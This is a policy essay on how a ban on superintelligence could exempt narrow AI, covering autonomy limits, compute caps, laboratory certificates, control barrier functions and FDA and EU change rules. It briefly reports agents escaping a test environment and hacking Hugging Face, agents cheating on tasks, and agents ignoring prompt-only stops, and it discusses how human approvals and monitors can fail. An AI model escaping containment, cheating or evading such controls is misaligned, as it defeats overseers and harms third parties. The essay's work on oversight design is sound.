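The main objection to limiting agency is economic, and the debate is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He objected that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique, which uses Google Maps as an example. Google Maps is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it has no goal of its own to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that the institute had not answered the point in clear writing.

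A planning tool can list the possible actions, predict the result of each, score the results and display the best action. An agent can do all of this and then carry the action out. The code for the two can differ by as little as one line.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool is not much easier to design than a safe agent, even if it sounds safer in English, though he did not completely deny that tools have some advantage. A system administrator in the same discussion described how tools become agents in everyday work. The administrator wrote programs to answer questions and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. The administrator made many errors before learning to do this without causing damage.

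The tool's own advice could also lead users to give it more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks for the best plan within the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The writer Gwern argues more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools that leave every action to a person will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents that act and learn for themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It adds that companies are building agents because their users want them.

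This has held up well as a prediction of what companies would do, but it is a weaker argument against regulation, because laws are only needed against products that people want. If agents are more profitable, limiting them will cost more and companies will try harder to get around the limit, but the danger that justified it remains.

How much a limit on autonomy hampers a system depends partly on how quickly its decisions have to follow one another. Most of the A-Lab's successes in 2023 did not need the closed loop, so requiring a chemist to approve each follow-up recipe would have delayed only a small part of the work. A similar rule would not work for a driverless taxi, because nobody can approve every lane change in time, and keeping a driver ready to take over would save no labour.

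Some experiments are faster still. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, considers a scientist who wants to follow a crack at a resolution of 100 nanometres as it grows by one micrometre a second. The crack covers 100 nanometres in 100 milliseconds. With a tenfold safety margin, the equipment has 10 milliseconds to take a reading, interpret it and respond. A person can set conditions for such an experiment beforehand but cannot approve each step as it happens.

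Aguirre acknowledges that doing without AGI would delay some medical advances, and he considers this a real loss. He would accept the delay because society could still get most of the benefits later, whereas a mistake made in a hurry might destroy it. This is a good argument for caution about superintelligence, but it doesn't justify taking driverless cars off the road, because society can recover from a car crash, however tragic.

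### Limits on computation

Perhaps a ban should ignore autonomy altogether, because an operator can remove an approval step in minutes and an inspector may never learn what the system did between visits. Chips are easier to track. Aguirre points out that one company makes the machines that etch AI chips and another manufactures most of the chips. Manufacturers can also build in features that reveal a chip's location, restrict which other chips it can connect to, or stop it working when a licence runs out. He proposes caps of 10^27 operations in training and 10^20 operations a second in use. The training cap is a thousand times the upper threshold in the MIRI draft.

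His way of counting would also cover some of the assemblies that a domain test misses, because the total for any output includes the training of every neural network that contributed to it. If a small enzyme model learned from data that a large general model had generated, the total for the enzyme model's output includes the large model's training. If a general agent calls the enzyme model, the total for the agent's answer includes the totals of both. A developer therefore couldn't make a general system look small by pointing to the specialised model inside it.

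Like the limits in the MIRI draft, however, the caps would lose their effect as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He therefore uses the caps as a backstop and relies on liability and the tiers for the rest.

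Computation is an even poorer guide to the risk of accidents. Aguirre says AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth as many operations as GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25. This puts AlphaFold at about 2 × 10^20, one-fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring. A model that used that much computation could run a hazardous laboratory and stay far below any cap.

Supporters of this approach could reply that accidents belong under chemical safety law and that a ban should focus on one problem. That is a reasonable defence of the caps, but someone still has to write the rules for unstaffed laboratories. The argument that anyone can change a system's autonomy is also weaker for laboratories than for software, because a furnace and a robot arm stay in one building, where an inspector can examine the wiring, door records and staff rota. An inspector would have much less to examine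 if the system were an agent on a rented server.

### Could an exempt laboratory speed up banned research?

If it could, its autonomy would affect the ban as well as the people nearby. No such ban is in force, so we can only guess how large the effect would be, but it could plausibly occur in several ways.

A materials laboratory might discover a better semiconductor. Faster chips would let smaller clusters do the same computation, and smaller clusters are harder to monitor. Aguirre expects feedback between AI and hardware to take years. Requiring a chemist to approve each experiment might slow this process a little, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the discovery.

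A system could also help researchers build superintelligence just by answering questions. Bengio and colleagues foresee Scientist AI being used, among other things, to help researchers do this more safely. A limit on autonomy would permit such a system because it would take no actions. Only a rule about the subject or the use could exclude it, and drafters would have to decide whether to write one.

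A general model that runs an exempt laboratory is a greater worry. A stronger model than GPT-5, with the computer and internet access that GPT-5 had at Ginkgo, could write and test software that improves AI agents while the robots incubate samples. The laboratory's official subject would still be proteins. Aguirre estimates that AI systems could create their own tools and supporting software in days or weeks, compared with one to two years for people to develop a new model with AI's help. A limit on autonomy or tool access would help directly, because it could require someone to review the code or could cut the connection to outside computers.

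Autonomy matters little for preventing superintelligence if the model is truly narrow, but a great deal if the exempt system contains a general model. For preventing harm, autonomy matters in both cases, and how much depends on what the equipment can do and who is near it.

### The same subject in a different building

Le Houx, who works at a British neutron source, designed the Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments (BASE) scale for large shared facilities that use powerful beams of X-rays or neutrons to study materials. Visiting researchers get only 48 to 96 hours with the equipment.

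| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Nothing; the user runs the experiment |
| 1 | Scripted | Follows fixed instructions, even if the sample fails |
| 2 | Reflexive | Adjusts simple settings, such as focus, from sensor readings |
| 3 | Heuristic | Finds and targets features the user has specified, within stated conditions |
| 4 | Supervisory | Plans work across many samples, subject to a human veto |
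| 5 | Autonomous | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its models without human intervention |

Le Houx considers level 5 a suitable goal for chemistry or microscopy laboratories run by their owners. He cites the A-Lab as an example, though that laboratory relied on its staff more than this suggests. He calls the same level an "unacceptable operational risk" at a national facility. Both places may study battery materials, but a failure at a shared facility is very expensive, and its visitors bring many different kinds of experiment. An agent that drove a motor too far could wreck equipment that other groups are waiting to use.

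The permitted level also depends on the type of experiment. An agent that searches for surprising data may study a faulty detector by mistake, because faults produce surprising data too. Le Houx would therefore initially allow level 4 only for predictable work, such as mapping how a material changes across a range of conditions. Experiments on unknown kinds of failure would stay at level 3, where a person checks the findings.

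He relies on the building as well as the software for safety. The facility would maintain physical interlocks that block dangerous movements whatever the agent commands, and it would be liable if an interlock failed to block one. He also gives a formula that makes the visitor liable for damage the facility's simulator had predicted. An exemption could apply the same principle by giving operators a wide choice of models where the setting limits the damage an agent can do, and imposing stricter requirements where it doesn't.

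BASE is the proposal of one researcher, Le Houx, who offers no accident statistics to support it. He classified five existing systems and put none above level 3, so he is ruling out something that large facilities may not yet have. Still, his reasons for ruling it out would apply to any subject, and a domain test would not account for them.

### The research exemption in European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of an AI system before anyone puts it on the market or into service. On one reading, this exemption covers the testing of AI agents even if an agent escapes its test environment and hacks another organisation, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

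The Act takes some account of setting, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion is hard to apply when an agent escapes a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory. The company can argue that it planned a contained test and that the escape was an accident, not a real-world trial, while a regulator can argue that the test entered real-world conditions when the agent reached a third party's server.

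The drafters of a superintelligence ban could avoid this argument by basing the exemption on what a system can reach, whatever its developer intended. A laboratory would then keep its exemption only while its AI could not reach computers or equipment outside the approved site.

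## How could such limits be written down and checked?

A limit on what a system can reach is useful only if an inspector can compare it with the actual machine. An inspector can easily check that a laboratory's AI cannot contact outside computers by trying to contact one. A rule that the AI must stay under meaningful human control is much harder to apply, because two inspectors could disagree about the same laboratory. A treaty or statute can't list every laboratory's robots, so the details would probably go into a certificate for each system.

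### What a certificate would have to cover

The nearest thing to a template comes from banking, where *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks. The proposal is a working draft, and experts in other fields would have to adapt its details.

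Hsu and colleagues attach the document to a deployment, because the same product carries different risks in a sealed test environment and on a live system. They identify the deployment by its model version, the software and settings around the model, its tools, its credentials, its operating environment, its accountable owner and the time when these were in force. For an exemption, this combination would be the certified configuration. If several agents work together, the document also shows how they are connected and what each may delegate. A general agent that calls an enzyme model would therefore need its own certificate.

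The institution then claims that the agent works reliably within four kinds of limit. Hsu and colleagues describe what would disprove each part of the claim:

| Part of the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| How autonomous the agent is | Approval logs show people accepting requests by reflex |
| The conditions it works in | The agent carries on after leaving them |
| The actions it may take | Its access rights allow an action that is not on the list |
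| The controls that contain it | A control appears in the documents but not in the running system |

A certificate can still mention a system's subject matter. The certificate proposed for business software in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists the domains an agent may reason about, the actions it may take, the safety properties it must always keep and the regulations that apply to it.

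Permissions need something outside the model to enforce them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. A research agent may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker even though its operator has prohibited it from placing one. Instructions in the agent's prompt can influence its behaviour, but they cannot enforce the prohibition. An inspector should therefore look for a program outside the model that would refuse the order.

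Safin and Balta describe several such controls. In "tool fencing", the tool itself checks every request, so the limit holds even if the model makes a request that exceeds it. A search tool might reach only one collection of documents, or a form might reject the model's entries in a field that only people should fill in. Ginkgo's validation program similarly checked GPT-5's plate designs. In "write staging", an agent can change only a draft, and the official record stays the same until someone commits the change.

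Safin and Balta also distinguish a checkpoint, where work always stops for a person at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. Checkpoints are easier to inspect because the log either contains an approval at that step or doesn't. An inspector checking escalations would have to work out which cases the agent should have referred to a person but didn't.

### Conditions instead of a subject

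Car makers already have a way to describe where a machine may act by itself, called an operational design domain. It is the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. According to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, these conditions can include the environment, the place, the time of day, and the traffic or road.

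Another glossary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system that may drive only on access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Most of these conditions could change during a single journey, even though the system's subject, driving, would stay the same.

The international standard *Road Vehicles* sets out a common format for these descriptions. It applies mainly to level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may need a person to take over, and level 4 cars, which need no person within their stated conditions. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its domain has no limits. An exemption for "driving" with no stated conditions treats every car as level 5.

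Guidance in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* says a developer who has written down the conditions must also show that the vehicle drives safely within them, notices when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control to a driver or by minimising the risk itself, for example by pulling over. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to restrict the conditions further.

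An enzyme laboratory could use the same three tests. Its conditions might include a particular strain of bacteria, sealed plates, a working air filter and a technician on call. A pressure sensor could detect a failed filter. The safe state needs more thought than it does for a car, because bacteria keep growing after the robots stop. The laboratory might have to move the plates to a refrigerator before shutting down.

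Hsu and colleagues borrow the operational design domain for their profiles but think it is insufficient by itself, because an AI agent can do many more things than a self-driving car can. They therefore list permitted actions and controls separately. For example, a laboratory could meet every operating condition on its list while its AI sent an unauthorised email.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and the certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A government body, a non-profit such as METR or a private company could issue it. Other developers and agents could read it in the agent's metadata before working with that agent.

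To apply, a developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", which is a documented argument that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. Like a safety case, it has objectives, arguments, evidence and a stated scope, but it concerns how involved the user is. For example, a developer might argue that an agent is at level 3 because it always consults its user before choosing a direction, and support this with records of it doing so.

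The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the agent meets the objectives in the case, the developer gets a certificate for that level. Otherwise the issuer asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both. The test copy needs the same prompts as the one customers will use, because a single sentence about acceptance changed how often Vaid's agents cheated.

Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. A standby user, who may be a person or another AI, is available to help. The evaluator chooses a success threshold T and proceeds as follows:

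1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts to give the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting an action. If that isn't enough, the next round adds level 3 help, such as advice and preferences. The user's involvement increases in this way until the agent reaches T, and the user records all of it.
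3. The evaluator reads the records from the successful round and assigns the level that best matches the user's role.

Suppose T is 90% and an agent that plans enzyme experiments completes 60% of its tasks alone. With approvals it completes 75%, and when it can also ask a biologist which designs to pursue it completes 93%, so it would be at level 3. Testing an agent down to level 1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save time by starting at the level they expect. If the agent reaches T, they test it again with less help, and if it doesn't, they add more.

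This gives information that other tests don't. Reading an agent's code is safe and takes little effort, but it doesn't show how the agent and its user will work together. Capability benchmarks such as OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, usually report how many tasks an agent completes, which doesn't show how often it has to stop for its user.

### What the autonomy test can miss

An assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but an exemption has to set the minimum supervision the operator must give it. The enzyme planner in the example is at level 3 because it often fails alone, but the company could still leave it unsupervised all night, and its poor score would then be a reason to worry.

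The test works better if the developer builds the stops into the software. An agent that cannot continue without a biologist's answer will fail the first round because nobody answers, however capable the agent is. Its level then depends on its design, as Feng and colleagues intend. If the stops are only instructions in a prompt, a capable agent might ignore them, or the operator might delete them after the test. A certificate should therefore require software that enforces the level.

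The result also depends on the threshold and the tasks. With T at 55%, the same enzyme planner could qualify as level 5. One very hard task could keep almost any agent out of level 5, since an agent has to pass all the main tasks. A completion rate can also hide a rare but serious failure. Hsu and colleagues therefore set minimum safety requirements, and an agent that fails one gets no profile even if its average performance is high.

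Even an accurate level may be a poor guide to risk, since a one-click approval may be all that separates level 4 from level 5. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's data, new users turned approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A certificate based on the default settings would have been wrong for all those sessions, even though the product's name and subject had not changed.

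The experienced users may still have been paying attention, since they interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That argument is reasonable when a programmer is watching a screen, but less convincing for a laboratory left unattended at night.

An inspector could look at the approval logs, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of careful review. At Ginkgo, only two of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, so someone who approved every plate without reading it would have been right 99.6% of the time and left almost the same log as a careful reviewer. The time spent on each approval is better evidence, though a person can leave a page open without reading it.

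A more reliable check is to plant flawed designs among the real ones and block the flawed ones from reaching the robots. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray display. An approver who catches each flaw only half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of catching ten out of ten.

At the highest tier of autonomy described by Hsu and colleagues, an agent acts without real-time human approval, software blocks any action outside its limits, and the system has a tested safe state for when it cannot continue. Their example is a program that accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds. A closed-loop laboratory is similar because it runs many experiments between human decisions, so its certificate would have to depend mainly on limits that machines enforce.

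### Limits that a laboratory can enforce

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out a design for such limits in self-driving laboratories. It is meant to catch instructions that are correctly written but dangerous to carry out, such as a valid command to heat a reactor too quickly. The design has three layers:

| Layer | What it does | How it limits the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | AI models propose experiments | It has no direct control of the hardware |
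| Orchestration | Software turns plans into steps | A "safety kernel" simulates each step and authorises or refuses it |
| Execution | Local controllers operate the equipment | They refuse commands that break physical limits, whatever the other layers have approved |

The safety kernel is a small, trusted program that makes the safety decisions. It treats the operational design domain as a list of mathematical constraints. If x is the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks, the domain is the set of states for which

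cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint i.

For a reactor with a limit of 80°C, one constraint would be c(x) = T − 80, where T is now the temperature.

Every operation follows a fixed sequence. The AI submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the whole operation, because a reactor might start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between. If the simulation stays within the limits, the robots carry out the operation and sensors confirm the result. If a check fails, the system aborts the operation and logs why. It signs the logs cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

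*Safe-SDL* illustrates this with an AI that planned to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted that the reactor would reach 300°C, so the safety kernel refused the request and prompted the AI to add the catalyst more slowly. The revised plan added the catalyst over 30 minutes and passed.

The execution layer also needs a rule for what to do from moment to moment, since a reactor at 79.9°C is within its limit but may be heating too fast to stop in time. *Safe-SDL* uses control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly a system may approach a limit. An engineer defines a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside it. The safe set is every state for which

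h(x) ≥ 0.

In its simplest form, the rule for staying in that set is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small.

For the reactor, the margin is h = 80 − T. Each degree of heating removes one degree of margin, so the rule becomes

dT/dt ≤ α(80 − T).

If α is 0.1 per minute, the limits are:

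| Temperature | Margin | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 60°C | 6°C a minute |
| 60°C | 20°C | 2°C a minute |
| 70°C | 10°C | 1°C a minute |
| 79°C | 1°C | 0.1°C a minute |
| 80°C | 0°C | None |

If the AI heats the reactor from 70°C as fast as the rule allows, the margin after t minutes is 10e^(−0.1t). The temperature reaches 76.3°C after 10 minutes and 79°C after 23, and never goes above 80°C.

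The controller changes the AI's commands as little as possible. At 70°C, it allows a request to heat by 0.5°C a minute but reduces a request for 3°C a minute to 1°C a minute. If α were 1 per minute, the AI could heat the reactor ten times as fast at the same temperature, but the equipment would have to slow the heating much more sharply near the limit.

This guarantees a physical bound if the engineers' model of the process is accurate and the equipment can do what the rule requires. Suppose the chemicals release enough heat to warm the reactor by 1.5°C a minute at 79°C, even with the heater off. The cooling system must remove at least 1.4°C a minute to satisfy the rule. If it can remove only 1°C a minute, no command will work, and the reactor will pass 80°C in about two minutes. A faulty sensor also weakens the guarantee. If the thermometer reads 2°C too low, the reactor could reach 82°C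 while the controller records 80°C.

Simulation can catch some of an AI agent's errors before a robot acts on them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google platform that tests each block of robot commands on a virtual copy of the laboratory before running it. In one experiment, an AI agent planned to lower eight pipettes into a trough. The simulator rejected the move because the pipettes spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The agent changed its plan to use seven.

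In another experiment, the agent had to dilute dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration each time. The commands passed the simulation, but most of the dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker at each step. The simulator tracked volumes but did not model how dense dye collects at the bottom of a well. The agent suggested poor mixing as a possible cause, and a human operator found the full explanation by watching the video. The mistake was harmless because Delley and colleagues have so far tested the platform only with dyes and water, but an equally small gap in a simulation of a reactive mixture might cause harm.

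*Safe-SDL* acknowledges that simulations need to be accurate, and that engineers can usually prove only a small part of a laboratory's software correct. It leaves measured results from deployments to a later version. The mathematics of the barrier is well established, but there is little evidence yet on how many accidents the whole design would prevent.

The barrier also can't detect the purpose of an experiment. A reactor at 65°C satisfies the rule whether it is making a perfume or a poison. *Safe-SDL* adds lists of permitted materials and prohibited compounds, which should stop many known dangers. But a list can't include a harmful substance that nobody has identified, so a certificate still needs to limit what the laboratory may be used for.

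### A sample certificate

The certificate below covers the enzyme model's closed loop with laboratory robots. The details are invented, and a real issuer would need biologists to set the limits. A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, so changing the file changes the code.

**Certificate for an autonomous enzyme laboratory**

| Item | Terms | What an inspector could check |
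|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company, with a named laboratory manager responsible | Site visit: ask the manager to explain the limits and stop the robots |
| Setting | One room at a stated address, with sealed plates and a working air filter | Site visit: examine the room, serial numbers and filter readings |
| Model | Enzyme model, version 2.1 | Site visit: calculate the file's fingerprint on the server and compare it with the certificate |
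| Orchestrator | A fixed scheduling program; no general-purpose AI | Site visit: list the installed software. Logs: look for traffic to AI providers |
| Purpose | Faster digestion of polyester | Logs: confirm that the model's score comes from polyester tests |
| Permitted tools | Simulation software, DNA assembler, pipetting robot, incubator and plate reader | Credentials: list everything the system's account can control |
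| Prohibited actions | Writing robot protocols, buying supplies, sending messages or changing its own limits | Credentials: try each action from the system's account |
| Network | Laboratory instruments and one internal database | Network rules: read the firewall settings and try to reach an outside address |
| Materials | One strain of bacteria and a list of chemicals, with at most 0.2 ml in each well | Site visit: count the stock. Logs: compare it with purchases and dispensed volumes |
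| DNA screening | Every design is screened for known toxins and pathogens before assembly | Logs: match designs to screening results. Site visit: submit a harmless test sequence that the screen should reject |
| Physical limits | The incubator cannot exceed 45°C | Site visit: request a higher temperature and measure the result with a separate thermometer |
| Autonomy | Level 4 at most; the system alerts a technician if it is blocked or a reading leaves its limits | Logs: compare alerts with instrument readings |
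| Approval | A named biologist approves each campaign of up to 10 rounds, with up to 20 plates a round; individual designs need no approval | Logs: check the date of approval and count the rounds and plates |
| Supervision | A technician can reach the room within 30 minutes | Logs: read the staff rota and door records. Site visit: trigger an unannounced alarm |
| Safe state | After an alarm, the robots move the plates to a refrigerator and stop | Site visit: watch this happen during the test alarm |
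| Date | The day on which this configuration took effect | Logs: look for later changes to software, accounts or equipment |

An inspector can do most of these checks without understanding how the model works, for example by testing whether the firewall blocks outside connections and whether the incubator stays at or below 45°C.

The logs are weaker evidence because the company keeps them. A cryptographic signature shows whether someone has changed an entry, but not whether someone ran an experiment without recording it. An inspector could compare the logs with things that are harder to hide, such as how many plates the company has bought and how many are left. One campaign may use at most 200 plates. If the company bought 500, has run one campaign and has 100 left, it needs to explain what happened to the other 200.

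Purpose is probably the hardest item to check. The polyester tests are useful evidence, because a closed loop can improve only what it measures. But they don't show whether an enzyme has some other property, or whether someone has taken copies of the model's designs to another laboratory. An exemption based only on domain would depend entirely on this item.

An inspector also needs to be independent. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between profiles that an institution asserts, validates by testing its own system, or has verified by an outside assessor. A company's own tests may be enough for a low-risk office tool. But a company that wants an exemption for an unattended biological laboratory has a strong reason to report good results, so an outside assessor should repeat at least the tests on which safety depends.

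Cloud laboratories would need a different arrangement, because customers may connect new agents every day. The same problem arises on platforms where bank employees build their own agents. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its staff do this. For such platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the whole platform, with a ceiling that no agent on it can exceed. In a cloud laboratory, the ceiling could cover the equipment, materials and network connections available to agents. Assessors would try to exceed the ceiling, and a single success would disprove the claim that it holds, for every agent that relied on it.

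### Why use is harder to check than training

The draft treaty largely avoids monitoring how people use AI. In their notes to Article VII, which covers the inspection of AI chips, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is "much easier to verify whether a new AI is being created" than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research that brings superintelligence closer.

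With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore permit only slow cables, so that a data centre could answer customers' questions but not train a large model. But they could not tell from the cables whether a model designs enzymes or writes code for AI research.

Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard monitoring use would be. AI companies already look for customers who are trying to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how much they miss. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder and more expensive as AI improves, and think it might become impossible.

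The treaty's other inspection methods include cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeating some of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results match. These would apply only to clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. A specialised enzyme model might need only one chip, so inspectors could have no reason to visit the laboratory that uses it. An exemption with limits on autonomy would require them to inspect the robots as well as the chips.

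The company that supplies a model often can't check such limits itself. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group separate requests from customers' programs into complete sessions. It can't always tell whether an action was real or simulated, or whether a person reviewed the result afterwards. It estimated that 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way, but that estimate relied on Claude's judgement of individual calls.

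Governments regularly inspect some private sites where the hazard justifies it. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that US slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. An enzyme laboratory would rarely need that much inspection. For an agent on a rented server, the sample certificate would not include the items on materials, physical limits and the room. The inspector would have to rely mainly on credentials, network rules and logs, all of which the operator can change through software.

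## Which changes after deployment should require a new certificate?

A certificate describes a laboratory as it was on one day. Staff will soon want to add an instrument, open a database or rearrange the night shift, and full recertification each time would cost more than many of these changes are worth. But if the company never has to renew the certificate, the laboratory will eventually be very different from the one that was certified.

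New model weights are the easy case because they change the file's fingerprint. The issuer should test the new version before the company uses it. Other changes do not alter the model itself.

### How a certificate lapses while the model stays the same

Suppose the company adds a machine that purifies proteins to its certified enzyme laboratory. The laboratory still works on polyester, but it can now produce concentrated enzyme instead of traces in a plate. Safin and Balta count a new tool or data source as an increase in agency only if it lets the system accomplish something it couldn't before, so a second copy of the simulation software would not count.

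Wider permissions can have the same effect as a new tool. For example, purchasing software may already be on the server, and an administrator can let the system place orders just by ticking a box. Safin and Balta also treat access to information as part of agency, so wider read access counts as well as wider write access.

Removing a human approval step increases autonomy without changing the system's tools. The company can also keep the step but assign it to another AI agent. Safin and Balta call this delegation and say it increases autonomy because an agent has replaced a person. The company's procedures would still show a review at that point.

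A new site can have weaker ventilation, flats upstairs or no technician within an hour's drive. A new operator may keep the room, the robots and the software, but different people will respond to alarms.

Someone outside the company can also change the system. If other programs can use the enzyme model's web form, a customer can replace an old AI agent with a much more capable one. The enzyme company may not notice, because the requests look the same. The customer should therefore have to renew the certificate for the combined system, since only the customer is sure to know which agent is calling the model.

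### Feng and colleagues' renewal rule

Under the scheme Feng and colleagues propose, a change to an agent's technical specifications or its environment can invalidate its autonomy certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates more situations where the agent may need its user's approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks that the agent and its user can hand to each other.

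To keep the certificate, the developer repeats the original procedure with the updated agent and a revised autonomy case. The issuer can complete the procedure faster if the updates are minor and the earlier case makes the revised one easy to approve.

This rule covers new tools, permissions and sites well, but Feng and colleagues don't define a minor update, so developers and issuers could argue about almost every change. They also make the developer responsible for renewal, although the operator often makes the change. For example, a laboratory that buys a certified system can remove an approval step without telling the developer. American medical-device regulation offers a way to define minor changes, and European law has a rule about who is responsible for major ones.

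### Change plans for American medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or recommends ventilator settings. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Developers retrain AI often, so they might have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

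The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether a person or the software itself will make them, and whether they will apply to every device or only at certain sites.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
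3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's current guidance, the August 2025 edition of the same document, keeps these three parts. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025), a group of national regulators, describes plans with the same structure.

A plan may cover better performance after retraining, new sources of the same kind of input, compatible hardware, or tuning for a particular group within the approved patient population. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer usually can't widen an approved plan on its own. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the agency can seize the product or seek an injunction.

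The 2024 edition illustrates the limits with an imaginary program that analyses photographs of skin lesions for a primary care provider:

| Change to the program | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on two more smartphones | No | Their cameras meet the plan's specifications, and performance is equivalent |
| It uses images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan did not include this technology |
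| Patients use it directly | Yes | This creates many risks that the plan did not address |

The version for patients resembles a laboratory without an approval step. The model examines the same skin lesions, but no health professional checks its output before the patient acts on it.

A manufacturer must also follow the planned method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company makes a planned improvement to ventilator software but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application.

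The FDA is considering how to handle generative AI, whose behaviour can change with its prompts and safeguards as well as its model. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not change policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper rates risk by how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output and by how independently the software acts. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Removing the supervisor would therefore raise a device's risk rating even if its medical subject stayed the same.

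The paper also raises the question of how to control later changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from an entry in the manufacturer's own records to prior FDA authorisation. The agency also sought comments on whether AI agents need extra oversight because they use external tools and give people fewer chances to review their work.

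Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggested in August that formal policy could be months or years away. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA has since made draft guidance on generative AI a top priority for the year ending in September 2027.

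### Substantial modification in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose.

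Intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so using a system in a new building or with a new kind of user could change its intended purpose, even if its subject stayed the same. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it uses takes on the provider's duties. An exemption could borrow this rule to make a laboratory responsible when it removes an approval step from a system it has bought.

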